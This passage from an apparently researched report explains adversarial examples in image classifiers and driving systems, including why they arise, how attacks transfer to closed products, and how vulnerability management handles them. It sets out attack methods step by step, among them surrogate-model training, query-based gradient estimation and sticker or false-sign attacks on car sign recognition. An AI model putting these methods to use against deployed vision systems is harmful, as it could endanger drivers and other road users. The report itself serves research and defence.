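A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary inputs but stops being useful when an attacker makes small, deliberate changes to the input. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor an animal's ears and tail over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

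Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by relabelling CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph slightly until a standard model misclassified it, then changed its label to match the model's mistake. A photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on this apparently mislabelled collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

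When the researchers chose the new labels at random, the new model reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% after normal training. If the perturbations had been meaningless quirks of the original model, the new one should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10%. In a harder version, the researchers always replaced each class with the same wrong class, so a model that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs cats. The new model still reached 43.7%.

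The paper reports an objection from Gabriel Goh, who found that visible features can leak a small amount of correct information into the random version. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the harder version, because its visible features point to the wrong answer and can only lower the score.

In a reverse experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training photographs so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an attack-resistant model remained informative. Ordinary training on these photographs produced a model with considerable resistance to attack. The weakness therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

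On this account, attacks transfer because models trained on similar data pick up the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the harder relabelled collection. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original model's adversarial examples. Five designs make a small sample, but the result matches the account's prediction.

Other adversarial examples do not fit this explanation. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer between models and from which a new model learns nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. Each bug is an individual weakness, even if most networks have some.

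Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Either paper could be right without contradicting the relabelling result, since the new model learned something from the perturbations that held for real photographs.

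### Is there room for a safe classifier?

If the data are to blame, a better classifier might still avoid the problem. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, asked whether any classifier could, and proved a theorem under these assumptions:

- Each image is a point in a cube with $n$ dimensions, one for each pixel value between 0 and 1.
- The images of class $c$ have a probability density that never exceeds some finite number $U_c$. If they were spread evenly over the whole cube, $U_c$ would be 1.
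- The classifier gives a label to every point in the cube, and gives the label $c$ to at most half of its volume.

Take a random image from class $c$. With probability at least

$$1 - U_c \, \frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

the classifier either gets it wrong already or gives another label to some point within distance $\varepsilon$. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The proof rests on the fact that the points with other labels fill at least half the cube. In many dimensions, extending so large a region by a short distance in every direction covers almost everything, so hardly any space remains for images of class $c$ that are far from the boundary.

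With $U_c = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the probability is 99.97%. A distance of 1 is short, since the diagonal of the cube is 100 for a picture with 10,000 pixel values. But real photographs are far from evenly spread, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Suppose the images of a class fill a smaller cube whose sides are a tenth as long. Then $U_c = 10^{10{,}000}$, and the theorem guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ passes about 60, although no two images in the class are more than 10 apart. Nobody knows the true $U_c$ for photographs of dogs, so the theorem doesn't show whether a safe dog classifier is possible.

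Shafahi and colleagues found the theorem's guarantee "particularly weak" for attacks that limit the change to each pixel, such as the fast gradient sign method. They also define an adversarial example as any nearby point with a different label, whether or not people would agree with it. A 3 carefully repainted as an 8 would count. The theorem would also apply to a person who labeled every possible image, so it cannot by itself explain why models make mistakes that people don't.

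More pixels do not by themselves make a classifier easier to fool. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises the theorem as showing that the probability approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, if the density stays bounded. That is true if the permitted distance grows with the cube's diagonal, but the formula above contains no $n$. Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 photographs, with 3,072 values each, to enlarged MNIST digits with 3,136. The CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). They attributed the difference mainly to the photographs' greater complexity, and called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance measure.

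*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) reached a more hopeful conclusion from an artificial task in which models had to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre. The models were vulnerable because they made a small number of ordinary errors, and in many dimensions even a tiny region of errors can lie close to most points. The paper argues that defence could still be possible despite such results, but would depend on models that make fewer ordinary errors.

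### Crowded representations

A newer explanation looks inside the network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the observation that networks represent more features than they have dimensions to store them in. An image classifier called ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 internal numbers. The features can't all be at right angles to one another, so they interfere. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and points in direction $v_i$ (of length 1), the network's reading of feature $j$ is

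$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j \cdot v_i)$$

If three features share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, the product $v_j \cdot v_i$ for each pair is $-0.5$. An attacker who lowers two of the features by 0.1 each raises the reading of the third by 0.1 without changing it directly. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, which keeps the interference small, but an attacker can choose combinations that never occur naturally.

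In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues could calculate the best attack from the arrangement of the features, and projected gradient descent found nearly identical attacks. As the arrangements in different artificial networks became more alike, the rate at which attacks transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Attacks on realistic image classifiers also showed the predicted structure. Stevinson and colleagues call this crowding of features superposition, and describe it as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) goes further and presents superposition as a serious candidate for the primary cause, while acknowledging that there is "no widely accepted explanation".

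This account is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' account, because patterns in the training data influence how a network arranges its features. On both accounts, models trained on similar data should share more weaknesses than models trained on different data.

### One perturbation for many images

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation $v$ that would change a network's label for most photographs. They required $v$ to be no larger than a limit $\xi$ and to succeed on at least a share $1 - \delta$ of images (here $\delta$ is the permitted failure rate, not a perturbation):

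$$\lVert v \rVert \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad P\big(\text{label}(x + v) \neq \text{label}(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Their method builds $v$ gradually from a collection of photographs:

1. Start with $v = 0$ and take the first photograph.
2. If adding $v$ already changes its label, go on to the next one.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that pushes the altered photograph across the boundary, and add that change to $v$.
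4. If $v$ is now larger than $\xi$, replace it with the nearest perturbation within the limit.
5. Continue through the photographs, several times if necessary, until $v$ changes enough labels.

They applied this to six well-known image networks, using 10,000 photographs to build the perturbations and letting each pixel value change by at most 10, about 4% of the typical maximum in an image. On 50,000 new photographs, the perturbations changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on the network. Even a perturbation built from 500 photographs changed more than 30% of the labels on one network that distinguishes 1,000 classes.

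A universal perturbation changed 85% of one network's labels, while random noise of the same Euclidean size changed 10%. To explain the difference, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined the direction of the shortest route across the decision boundary from each of many photographs. These directions were strongly related. A random perturbation restricted to the 100 most common directions changed 38% of labels, so a perturbation that works on one photograph has a good chance of working on another.

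The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) points out that "universal" here means across images, not across models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested transfer across models by applying each network's perturbation to the other five networks, where it changed between 39% and 74% of the labels. The perturbation built on the VGG-16 network transferred best overall, changing at least 55% of the labels on every other network.

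These rates are far higher than noise achieves, so the six networks clearly share a weakness. But even the most successful transfer left about a quarter of the labels unchanged. The networks also differed much more in design than in data, since all six classified the same ImageNet photographs. The experiment is therefore evidence of a weakness common to ImageNet classifiers, but it did not provide an input that fools them all.

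### How far "universally" holds

Some networks come with proofs about how they behave under attack. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, describe the basic guarantee for a network whose score $f(x)$ is positive for one class and negative for the other. If the score can never change by more than $K$ times the distance between two inputs, no perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

can change the label. The toy detector with 10,000 weights has $K = 1$, so an input with a score of $-1$ is safe within a Euclidean distance of 1. The attack that fooled it had a length of 3.

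Hu and colleagues used a form of gradient descent to train networks of this kind with one to two billion parameters. Within the proven distance, no attacker can change the label, regardless of what they know or how long they try. CERT/CC's formal statement covers a "broadly defined" set of networks and makes no exception for these. Its plain-language claim is easier to defend because it refers to standard use, and most developers don't train networks with such guarantees.

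Attackers can still fool a certified network, either with changes larger than the proof covers or on photographs it doesn't cover. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), a CIFAR-10 classifier was provably correct on 70.6% of test photographs for any perturbation with a Euclidean length up to 0.14. Its accuracy fell to 21.0% when an attack could change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The two figures are consistent because such an attack can be about twelve times as long as the proven distance. The weakness and its severity are therefore better described as common than as universal.

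Recent work extends the finding to large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested universal perturbations on four such models and three datasets, and reports strong results. The perturbations transferred better between models than between datasets, which the paper attributes to differences between the datasets' images. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) also found several current models vulnerable to altered images, but left transfer between designs to future work. The weakness therefore affects newer models as well as older image classifiers, though fooling several models separately is weaker evidence of a shared cause than finding one perturbation that fools them all.

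Both studies concern attacks through images, so they don't establish that models that read only text have the same weakness. Superposition gives some reason to expect that they do, because language models also represent far more features than they have dimensions. Prompt injection exploits a different weakness that language models share.

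## Exploitation: carrying an attack over to a closed commercial product

The second premise of McAfee's argument is that attacks built on open models also work on closed products, so keeping a model's parameters secret offers little protection. Tests on online services strongly support this premise. Tests on recent cars have had mixed results, and success depends heavily on which mistake the attacker wants the car to make.

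### Building a surrogate

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, described a way to attack a model whose owner reveals nothing except the label it gives to each input. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Collect a small set of suitable inputs. Papernot and colleagues started with 100 pictures of handwritten digits.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
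3. Train a surrogate on these inputs and labels.
4. Make a new input from each existing one by shifting it slightly in the direction that most affects the surrogate's score for its label. Have the target label the new inputs, add them to the set and retrain the surrogate.
5. After a few rounds of step 4, make adversarial examples against the surrogate with an ordinary white-box attack and send them to the target.

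If $S$ is the current set, $O(x)$ the target's label for $x$, and $f_{O(x)}$ the surrogate's score for that label, step 4 produces

$$S_{\text{new}} = S \,\cup\, \big\{\, x + \lambda \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x f_{O(x)}(x)\big) \;:\; x \in S \,\big\}$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the shift. The set doubles each round, so 100 pictures become 800 after three rounds. The shifted pictures show the attacker how the target responds to exactly those changes that matter to the surrogate, which random pictures would rarely do.

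The surrogate can have a different design from the target. When Papernot and colleagues tried the method on their own models, neural-network surrogates agreed with most targets on about 77% to 83% of test digits. The exception was a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, where agreement was only 48%.

They then attacked two commercial services, run by Amazon and Google, that train a model on whatever data a customer uploads. Their surrogate used logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs. After 800 queries, Amazon's model got 96.19% of the altered digits wrong and Google's got 88.94% wrong. When they used a neural network as the surrogate, with the same number of queries, Amazon's model got 87.44% wrong.

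These rates are impressive, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Each pixel could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easy to see. Papernot and colleagues had uploaded the training digits themselves, and the 100 starting pictures came from the same collection. Amazon's service happened to use logistic regression, the same type of model as the best surrogate. The services also received the altered digits directly as files rather than through a camera.

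### How well attacks transfer

The same paper compared transfer between several kinds of model. In 2020, McAfee cited the paper's finding that adversarial examples made for a nearest-neighbour model fooled a support vector machine 82.16% of the time. A nearest-neighbour model gives each input the label of the most similar training examples. A support vector machine separates classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. McAfee presented the figure as a result about malware detection, but the experiment used handwritten digits.

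The 82.16% was also one of the higher rates. Depending on which kind of model the researchers had used to make them, the examples fooled a decision tree between 47.20% and 89.29% of the time, but a neural network only between 0.82% and 38.27% of the time. Most commercial cameras now use neural networks, so we can infer little about them from the 82.16% rate.

Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) describes a test with 50 neural networks and 50 support vector machines, all trained on digits. Examples made on the neural networks fooled the support vector machines much more often than random changes did, but examples made on the support vector machines were only slightly better than random at fooling the neural networks. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies two main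 influences on transfer, the complexity of the surrogate and the vulnerability of the target. An attacker can choose a better surrogate, but only the manufacturer can change the product's vulnerability.

Whether an attack transfers also depends on the attacker's goal. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, reports that research on large image models found that untargeted examples transfer easily, whereas targeted ones rarely produce the chosen label on another model. An attacker who wants a camera to read 85 therefore has a harder task than one who will accept any wrong reading. The distinction doesn't apply to a malware detector with only two labels, because its only possible mistake about a malicious file is to call it harmless.

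### Attacks that only query the target

An attacker can also work directly from the target's outputs, without a surrogate. SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022) claims that the academic literature uses "black box attacks" only for methods that need no model internals at all, but Papernot and colleagues also used the term for surrogate attacks.

Suppose the target returns probabilities. The attacker can then estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time:

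$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ stands for a change to value $i$ alone. Each value takes two queries. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries, and an attack may need many gradients. Attackers can save queries by changing many pixels at once in random directions. If the target returns only a label, they can start from a picture it already mislabels and move that picture gradually towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong.

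Sending thousands of queries may be practical with an online service, but it is impractical with a car. The sign reader in the Harman experiment worked only while the car was moving, so each query meant printing a sign and driving past it. At three minutes per drive, 6,144 queries would take almost 13 days without a break. With a surrogate, the attacker can do nearly all of this work on their own computer.

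A few well-chosen queries can still be enough. For *MobilBye*, researchers projected fake speed limit signs in front of a car with a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera unit, and watched its display. They had no surrogate model and computed no gradients. The sign's colours made no difference, but the unit ignored signs in all seven wrong shapes they tried. It read a limit of 71 km/h as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. A person would read those numbers correctly. The unit may have misread them because it output the closest limit it had a label for. It registered a projection that lasted a tenth of a second. In a final test, a drone carried the projector over a city street with a 30 km/h limit, and the unit displayed 90.

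McAfee combined the two methods in its test on the Teslas, using a surrogate model to choose the sticker positions and trial and error on the car to arrive at the single strip of tape.

### Perturbations that survive a moving camera

Transfer between models isn't enough to fool a moving car, because an ordinary adversarial example often stops working after a small rotation. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method called expectation over transformation to deal with this problem. The Harman researchers used a version of it when they optimised over many simulated views.

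Let $T$ be a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or some camera noise. The attacker chooses how likely each transformation is, and then looks for an altered picture $x'$ that does well on average:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[ \log P\big(t \mid T(x')\big) \; - \; \lambda \, d\big(T(x'),\, T(x)\big) \Big]$$

$P(t \mid T(x'))$ is the probability the model gives to the attacker's chosen label $t$ after the transformation. The distance $d$ measures how different the altered and original pictures look, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. The program can't average over every possible view, so it draws a new random sample at each step and follows that sample's gradient.

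The logarithm favours perturbations that work from every view over those that work very well from only one. With five equally likely views, for example, one perturbation might give the chosen label a probability of 99% from straight ahead but 1% from the other four, for an average log-probability of about $-3.7$. Another might give it 60% from all five, for an average of about $-0.5$. If the two look equally different from the original, the method selects the second, which would fool the model from all five views.

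For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues included the rendering of the object in $T$, which let them optimise its surface colours for many poses at once. They 3D-printed a turtle designed to make Inception-v3, a public image classifier, classify it as a rifle, and photographed it 100 times from various positions. The classifier labelled 82% of the photographs "rifle", gave 16% some other wrong label, and labelled only 2% "turtle". A printed baseball designed to pass for an espresso succeeded in 59% of its photographs. A drawback of the method is that covering a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation.

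Athalye and colleagues made their attack work across changing views, but they had full access to the classifier and so did not test transfer. An attack on a commercial car has to work across changing views and also transfer to a model the attacker can't inspect, as the successful Harman signs did.

### Thirty attempts to hide a sign

The Harman and McAfee experiments each involved very few car models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested more cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and presented the results at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2025. They wanted to know whether published attacks would hide a sign from a modern commercial car, meaning the car would not detect it at all.

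Wang's team chose three attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). No one had released code for them, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. On the original models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE performed about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB performed better. The team then computed stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign, using two open detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, as surrogates.

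The four cars were 2023 or 2024 models from popular brands. Wang and colleagues listed five models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but did not say which four they tested. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which made five functions to attack. With three attacks and two surrogates, the team had 30 combinations and tried each three times. They drove at 5 mph on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as a success if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

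All five functions recognised unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

FTE had the best published transfer rate and a reported success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four of these cars. A high transfer rate between research models therefore did not reliably predict which attack would work on a product.

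In all three attempts, the two successful combinations hid the stop sign from the car that recognised both kinds of sign. This car's stop-sign detection was easier to fool than the research models. Wang and colleagues could only guess why. One of their suggestions is that the manufacturer had tried to reduce false alarms, which could make a detector more likely to miss a partly disguised sign.

The 6.67% figure averages very unequal cases, so it may mislead someone who wants to know the risk to a particular car. An attacker who had tried all six stop-sign designs on that one model would know which two to use, but would have nothing that worked on the other four functions. Three attempts are also very few. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%, and three failures with a rate as high as about 70%. The team argued that more attempts would probably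 not change the outcomes, since each approach already gives the camera several chances to detect the sign. Testing 14 signs three times took more than two hours per car, and the light would have changed during longer sessions.

Wang and colleagues estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2% of cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" seems too strong, because the figure includes every sale by all five brands on their list, even though they tested only one model each from four of those brands.

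### Signs that the car stores

The comparison with 51.6% also mixes two kinds of success. The original papers mostly reported model-level success, meaning the share of camera frames or distances at which a detector missed the sign. Wang and colleagues measured what the car finally displayed, which also depends on the software around the model.

They found that in three of the four cars, that software stored a detected sign until the car had passed the sign's position. Ordinary tracking software keeps a detected object for about three seconds at most. To test this, they parked each car in front of a sign, showed the sign for one to three seconds and then hid it. After waiting for up to a minute, they drove past the empty spot, and those three cars still treated the sign as present in every test.

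Stored signs make hiding much harder, because a single detection on the way to the sign defeats the attack. They make it easier to create a false sign, because a single false detection is enough. If the car has $m$ separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign, the chances of success are

$$P(\text{hide}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j \qquad\qquad P(\text{false sign}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - q_j)$$

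where $p_j$ is the chance that the sign stays hidden at moment $j$, and $q_j$ is the chance that a false sign registers then. The number of moments is $m = d/(v\tau)$, where $d$ is the distance at which the camera begins to detect signs, $v$ is the car's speed and $\tau$ is the time it needs to store one.

A car that detects signs from 30 metres and travels at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) has two seconds to read a sign as it approaches. The projections onto the Mobileye unit suggest that it can store a sign in a tenth of a second, which would give the car 20 chances. A sticker that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance would hide it for the whole approach with a probability of only $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, whereas a false sign that registers just 10% of the time at each chance would register at least once with a probability of $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%.

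Wang and colleagues used two to five moments in their illustration. With five, the same two attacks would succeed 59% and 41% of the time. The multiplication also assumes that the moments are independent, although neighbouring frames look much alike. If each attack either succeeded at every moment or failed at every moment, the success rates would stay at 90% and 10%. The rates for a real car probably lie between these extremes.

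The formulas made published attacks look much weaker. With full knowledge of the detector, RP2 hid a printed stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its calculated success over a whole approach was only 6.6%. It worked almost perfectly from 20 to 30 metres away but only 10% of the time from 5 to 10 metres, where a car would see and store the sign. When the team transferred all three attacks to six other open detectors, the average success rate was 39.1% per frame and 12.6% over an approach. The lower figure is much closer to what the team saw on the cars.

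However, storage can't be the whole explanation. The one car that did not store signs still resisted all six attacks. The car whose stop-sign detection failed did store them, so those two attacks must have kept the sign hidden throughout the approach. Some other difference between the products determined which failed, and nobody outside the companies can inspect the models to identify it.

McAfee's tape changed the number on a sign rather than hiding the sign, so the NDSS measurement doesn't directly retest it. Wang and colleagues left attacks that change a reading to later work, but they described how storing readings might affect them. If the system keeps the first reading, the attack has to work when the sign is farthest away. If each new reading replaces the last, the attack has to work when the car is closest to the sign. In both cases a single reading decides the result, so repeated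 detections wouldn't ruin the attack, as they do for hidden signs, or help it, as they do for false ones.

### False signs on commercial cars

According to the formulas, attacks with false signs should work much better on commercial cars than attempts to hide real ones. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, a preprint that shares two authors with the NDSS study. They used an image generator to design pictures that look like advertising logos or graffiti to people but like a particular traffic sign to a detector. An attacker could print one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching any real sign.

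The design has to fool the detector without becoming an actual sign. An earlier attack with an image generator often left in the word "STOP" or a digit. In Ma and colleagues' user study, 68% of people recognised that attack's pictures as traffic signs, so a camera that did the same was hardly making a mistake. Ma's team therefore kept such features out of the generator's instructions and added a penalty to steer it away from them. They also optimised the pictures over random changes of view, as Athalye's team had done.

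Researchers built the attack with full knowledge of open detectors, then tried it on the sign recognition of two commercial car brands, using two types of sign. It succeeded 97% of the time. This is the strongest support so far for the claim that attacks carry over to closed products. It also fits the prediction about stored signs, since a picture with only a 16% chance of registering at any one moment would have a 97% chance of registering at least once over 20 independent moments.

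Storage may not explain the difference, because the attack was also newer and more sophisticated than the three that Wang and colleagues had rebuilt. Its success rate across conditions in physical tests was 83.3%, about five times that of SIB's false signs. Testing the same pictures on a car that doesn't store signs would help separate the two explanations.

### From the display to the road

A car that shows the wrong sign on its dashboard will not necessarily make a wrong manoeuvre. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving with PASS, an evaluation platform, where their false stop signs caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time and the attacks they used for comparison never did. However, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but did not affect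 a complete driving system, because its tracking, planning and control software compensated for the errors.

Measuring such effects requires closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what its camera sees next. *AD$^2$* (2026) calls these tests "still rarely adopted" in research on attacks against driving systems. In its own tests in the CARLA driving simulator, interfering with only some of the camera's frames made the cars drive significantly worse.

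Those cars had end-to-end systems, which go from camera images to driving decisions without a separate sign reader. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on similar systems in a benchmark built from driving logs. In one system, the patches raised the rate of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%, but never made it leave the road or drive the wrong way. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a more ambitious attack, meant to lead a car along a route the attacker chooses. Its physical tests used a Donkey Car, a small hobby vehicle with a single camera, on indoor tracks. A production car may also have radar, maps and braking rules that could override the model's wrong decisions, so the effect of these attacks on production cars is still unknown.

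## Vulnerability: how a weakness in a model differs from a flaw in software

A strip of tape that makes a camera read a speed-limit sign as 85 exploits a weakness in a learned model, but security teams would not necessarily call that weakness a vulnerability. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability: any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Under this definition, a vulnerability can result from a design decision or a change in a product's surroundings, as well as from a programming mistake. Image classifiers had no vulnerability to stickers on stop signs until developers put them in self-driving cars, just as buildings had none to aeroplanes before aeroplanes were invented.

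A misread sign fits the definition if the camera has an implicit policy to report the speed limit that people see. Most people would accept such a policy for a camera that sets a car's speed, but perhaps not for an app that sorts holiday photographs. The same weakness can therefore be a vulnerability in one product and a nuisance in another.

### Four levels

Spring and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a product can be vulnerable:

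- **Configuration:** The software is sound, but someone has set it up insecurely, for example by letting every user of a computer overwrite its system programs.
- **Implementation:** The flaw is in the code that a supplier distributes. A security notice usually lists the affected versions.
- **Protocol:** The flaw is in an agreed way of exchanging information, such as Bluetooth, so every product that follows the protocol inherits it.
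- **Algorithm:** The flaw is in a mathematical procedure, and every protocol or product that relies on the procedure inherits it.

Most security work concerns implementation flaws. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, the standard public label for one known vulnerability in a product, also usually refers to a flaw of this kind. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) accepts only flaws that have a CVE identifier, and according to Spring and colleagues, US agencies usually take an order to patch "all known vulnerabilities" to mean the ones in that database.

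A separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists kinds of weakness rather than individual cases. "Buffer overflow" is a CWE entry, and a buffer overflow in a particular web browser can have its own CVE identifier. CWE-1039 covers recognition systems that handle adversarial perturbations badly.

### A buffer overflow and a misread sign

Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes of memory for a user's name and copies in whatever arrives without checking its length. A 200-byte name overwrites the next 136 bytes. If those bytes include the address of the code the program will run next, an attacker can replace the address and take control.

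| | Buffer overflow | Misread speed limit sign |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lies | In code that copies without checking the length | Across the model's parameters, training data and training method |
| Version number | Usually a known range of releases | The model may have one, but its successor may share the weakness |
| Exact reproduction | Usually, with the same input | With the same image file, but not always with the same physical sign |
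| Who can fix it | The programmers, by adding a length check | The manufacturer can retrain the model or add checks around it, but nobody has a complete fix |

The most important difference is that a model has no faulty line of code to correct. If a long name makes a program overflow its memory, a programmer can add the missing length check and then show that no name will cause an overflow. The manufacturer of a model that reads signs could train it to ignore one strip of tape and still not know how it would read a sign with a new sticker on it.

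### MD5 and the missing replacement

Ordinary software also has flaws that no line of code causes. The hash function MD5 turns a file of any length into a 128-bit fingerprint, and programs have used these fingerprints to check that a file is the one somebody approved. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some files must share one, but the check is safe as long as nobody can find two that do.

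By 2008, attackers could in practice create a harmless file and a harmful one with the same MD5 fingerprint, get the first approved and then swap in the second. Every correct implementation of MD5 had this flaw, because each computed what the specification required. The flaw nevertheless has a CVE identifier, CVE-2004-2761.

Developers could replace MD5 with a newer hash function such as SHA-256, which does the same job and has no known collisions. A similar replacement for a learned sign reader would have to be just as accurate without the weakness. Switching to another kind of learning doesn't remove the weakness, since Papernot's team also fooled decision trees and support vector machines. Networks with proven guarantees come closest, but the proofs cover only small changes to some inputs. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent.

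It would also be hard to tell whether a replacement sign reader had succeeded. We can check exactly whether two files share a fingerprint, but nobody can write an equally exact specification for a sign reader, because it would have to include how people would read every possible picture.

### VU#425163 as a record

CERT/CC's note on gradient descent, VU#425163, describes an algorithm-level vulnerability. Such notes normally name the affected products, but CERT/CC neither notified nor listed any vendors because the note describes no specific instance of the problem. The vulnerability has no CVE identifier, and CERT/CC says it knows of no specific practical solution.

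The CERT/CC note gives the flaw a severity score of 0 on a scale where 10 is the worst. Every field used to calculate the score is blank, so the zero means that nobody rated the flaw, not that CERT/CC considered it harmless. The note had reached revision 25 by June 2020, so the blanks are unlikely to be an oversight.

Spring and colleagues, who include three of the note's four authors, tried to work out a score with CVSS, the standard severity scale, which combines answers to eight questions about how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage follows. In their reasonable worst case, the attack works over a network, is easy, and needs neither a login nor any action by the user. Its effects spread beyond the model, and a fooled car might crash. These answers give the maximum score of 10.0, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. They suspected CVSS itself was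 unsuitable.

One problem with the score is that it combines different products, pairing the easy remote attack on an online classifier with the crash of a car. If an analyst counts a sticker on the road as a physical attack, the same formula gives 7.3. An online photo album that files a picture under the wrong heading might score 5.3. A severity score for the algorithm alone therefore means very little.

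### Identifiers for algorithms and for models

Spring and colleagues ran two thought experiments, one assigning CVE identifiers to learning algorithms and the other to individual trained models. Their example of a vulnerable model came from a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two public object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. They called the imaginary identifier "CVE-tee". They followed both ideas through the six stages of vulnerability management.

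Vulnerability discovery would change little, except that researchers who attack models would count as vulnerability researchers. But Spring's team believed that every trained model of the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. If so, every model would have an open vulnerability identifier from the moment it was released.

At intake, analysts decide which reports are urgent. There are few learning algorithms, but each could receive the maximum severity score. Most models, which are far more numerous, would probably score as critical. The team expected no more than several hundred extra identifiers a year, compared with about 20,000 assigned in 2019, so the number alone would be manageable.

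Analysis means finding the cause of a flaw and a countermeasure. Nobody could say what to change for either gradient descent or the T-shirt, but advice can be more specific when it addresses a particular model and attack. For gradient descent, an analyst can recommend only general precautions. For the T-shirt, the analyst could suggest an infrared camera, since a heat pattern is harder to wear than a printed one.

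Coordination brings the person who found the flaw together with the people who must respond. This is difficult when the flaw is in gradient descent, because nobody owns it and there is no list of products that use it. A model usually has an identifiable publisher, but there is no list of the products built on it either. Spring and colleagues also worried that researchers would stop sharing models if an identifier looked like a mark against their work.

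Disclosure would bring a conflict of customs. Security researchers usually warn the vendor before publishing, while machine-learning researchers usually publish without warning.

Identifiers for algorithms seem least useful for response. A scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server can look up its known flaws and recommend an update. No simple scan can find products trained by gradient descent, and a security team that found one would have no update to install.

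Identifiers for models seem more practical, because a model is a file that somebody publishes and can replace. CVE-2019-8760 may already be an example. It concerned a flaw in Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner's face, and Apple said it had fixed the flaw by improving the machine-learning models. Apple released no details, so outsiders can't tell how general the improvement was.

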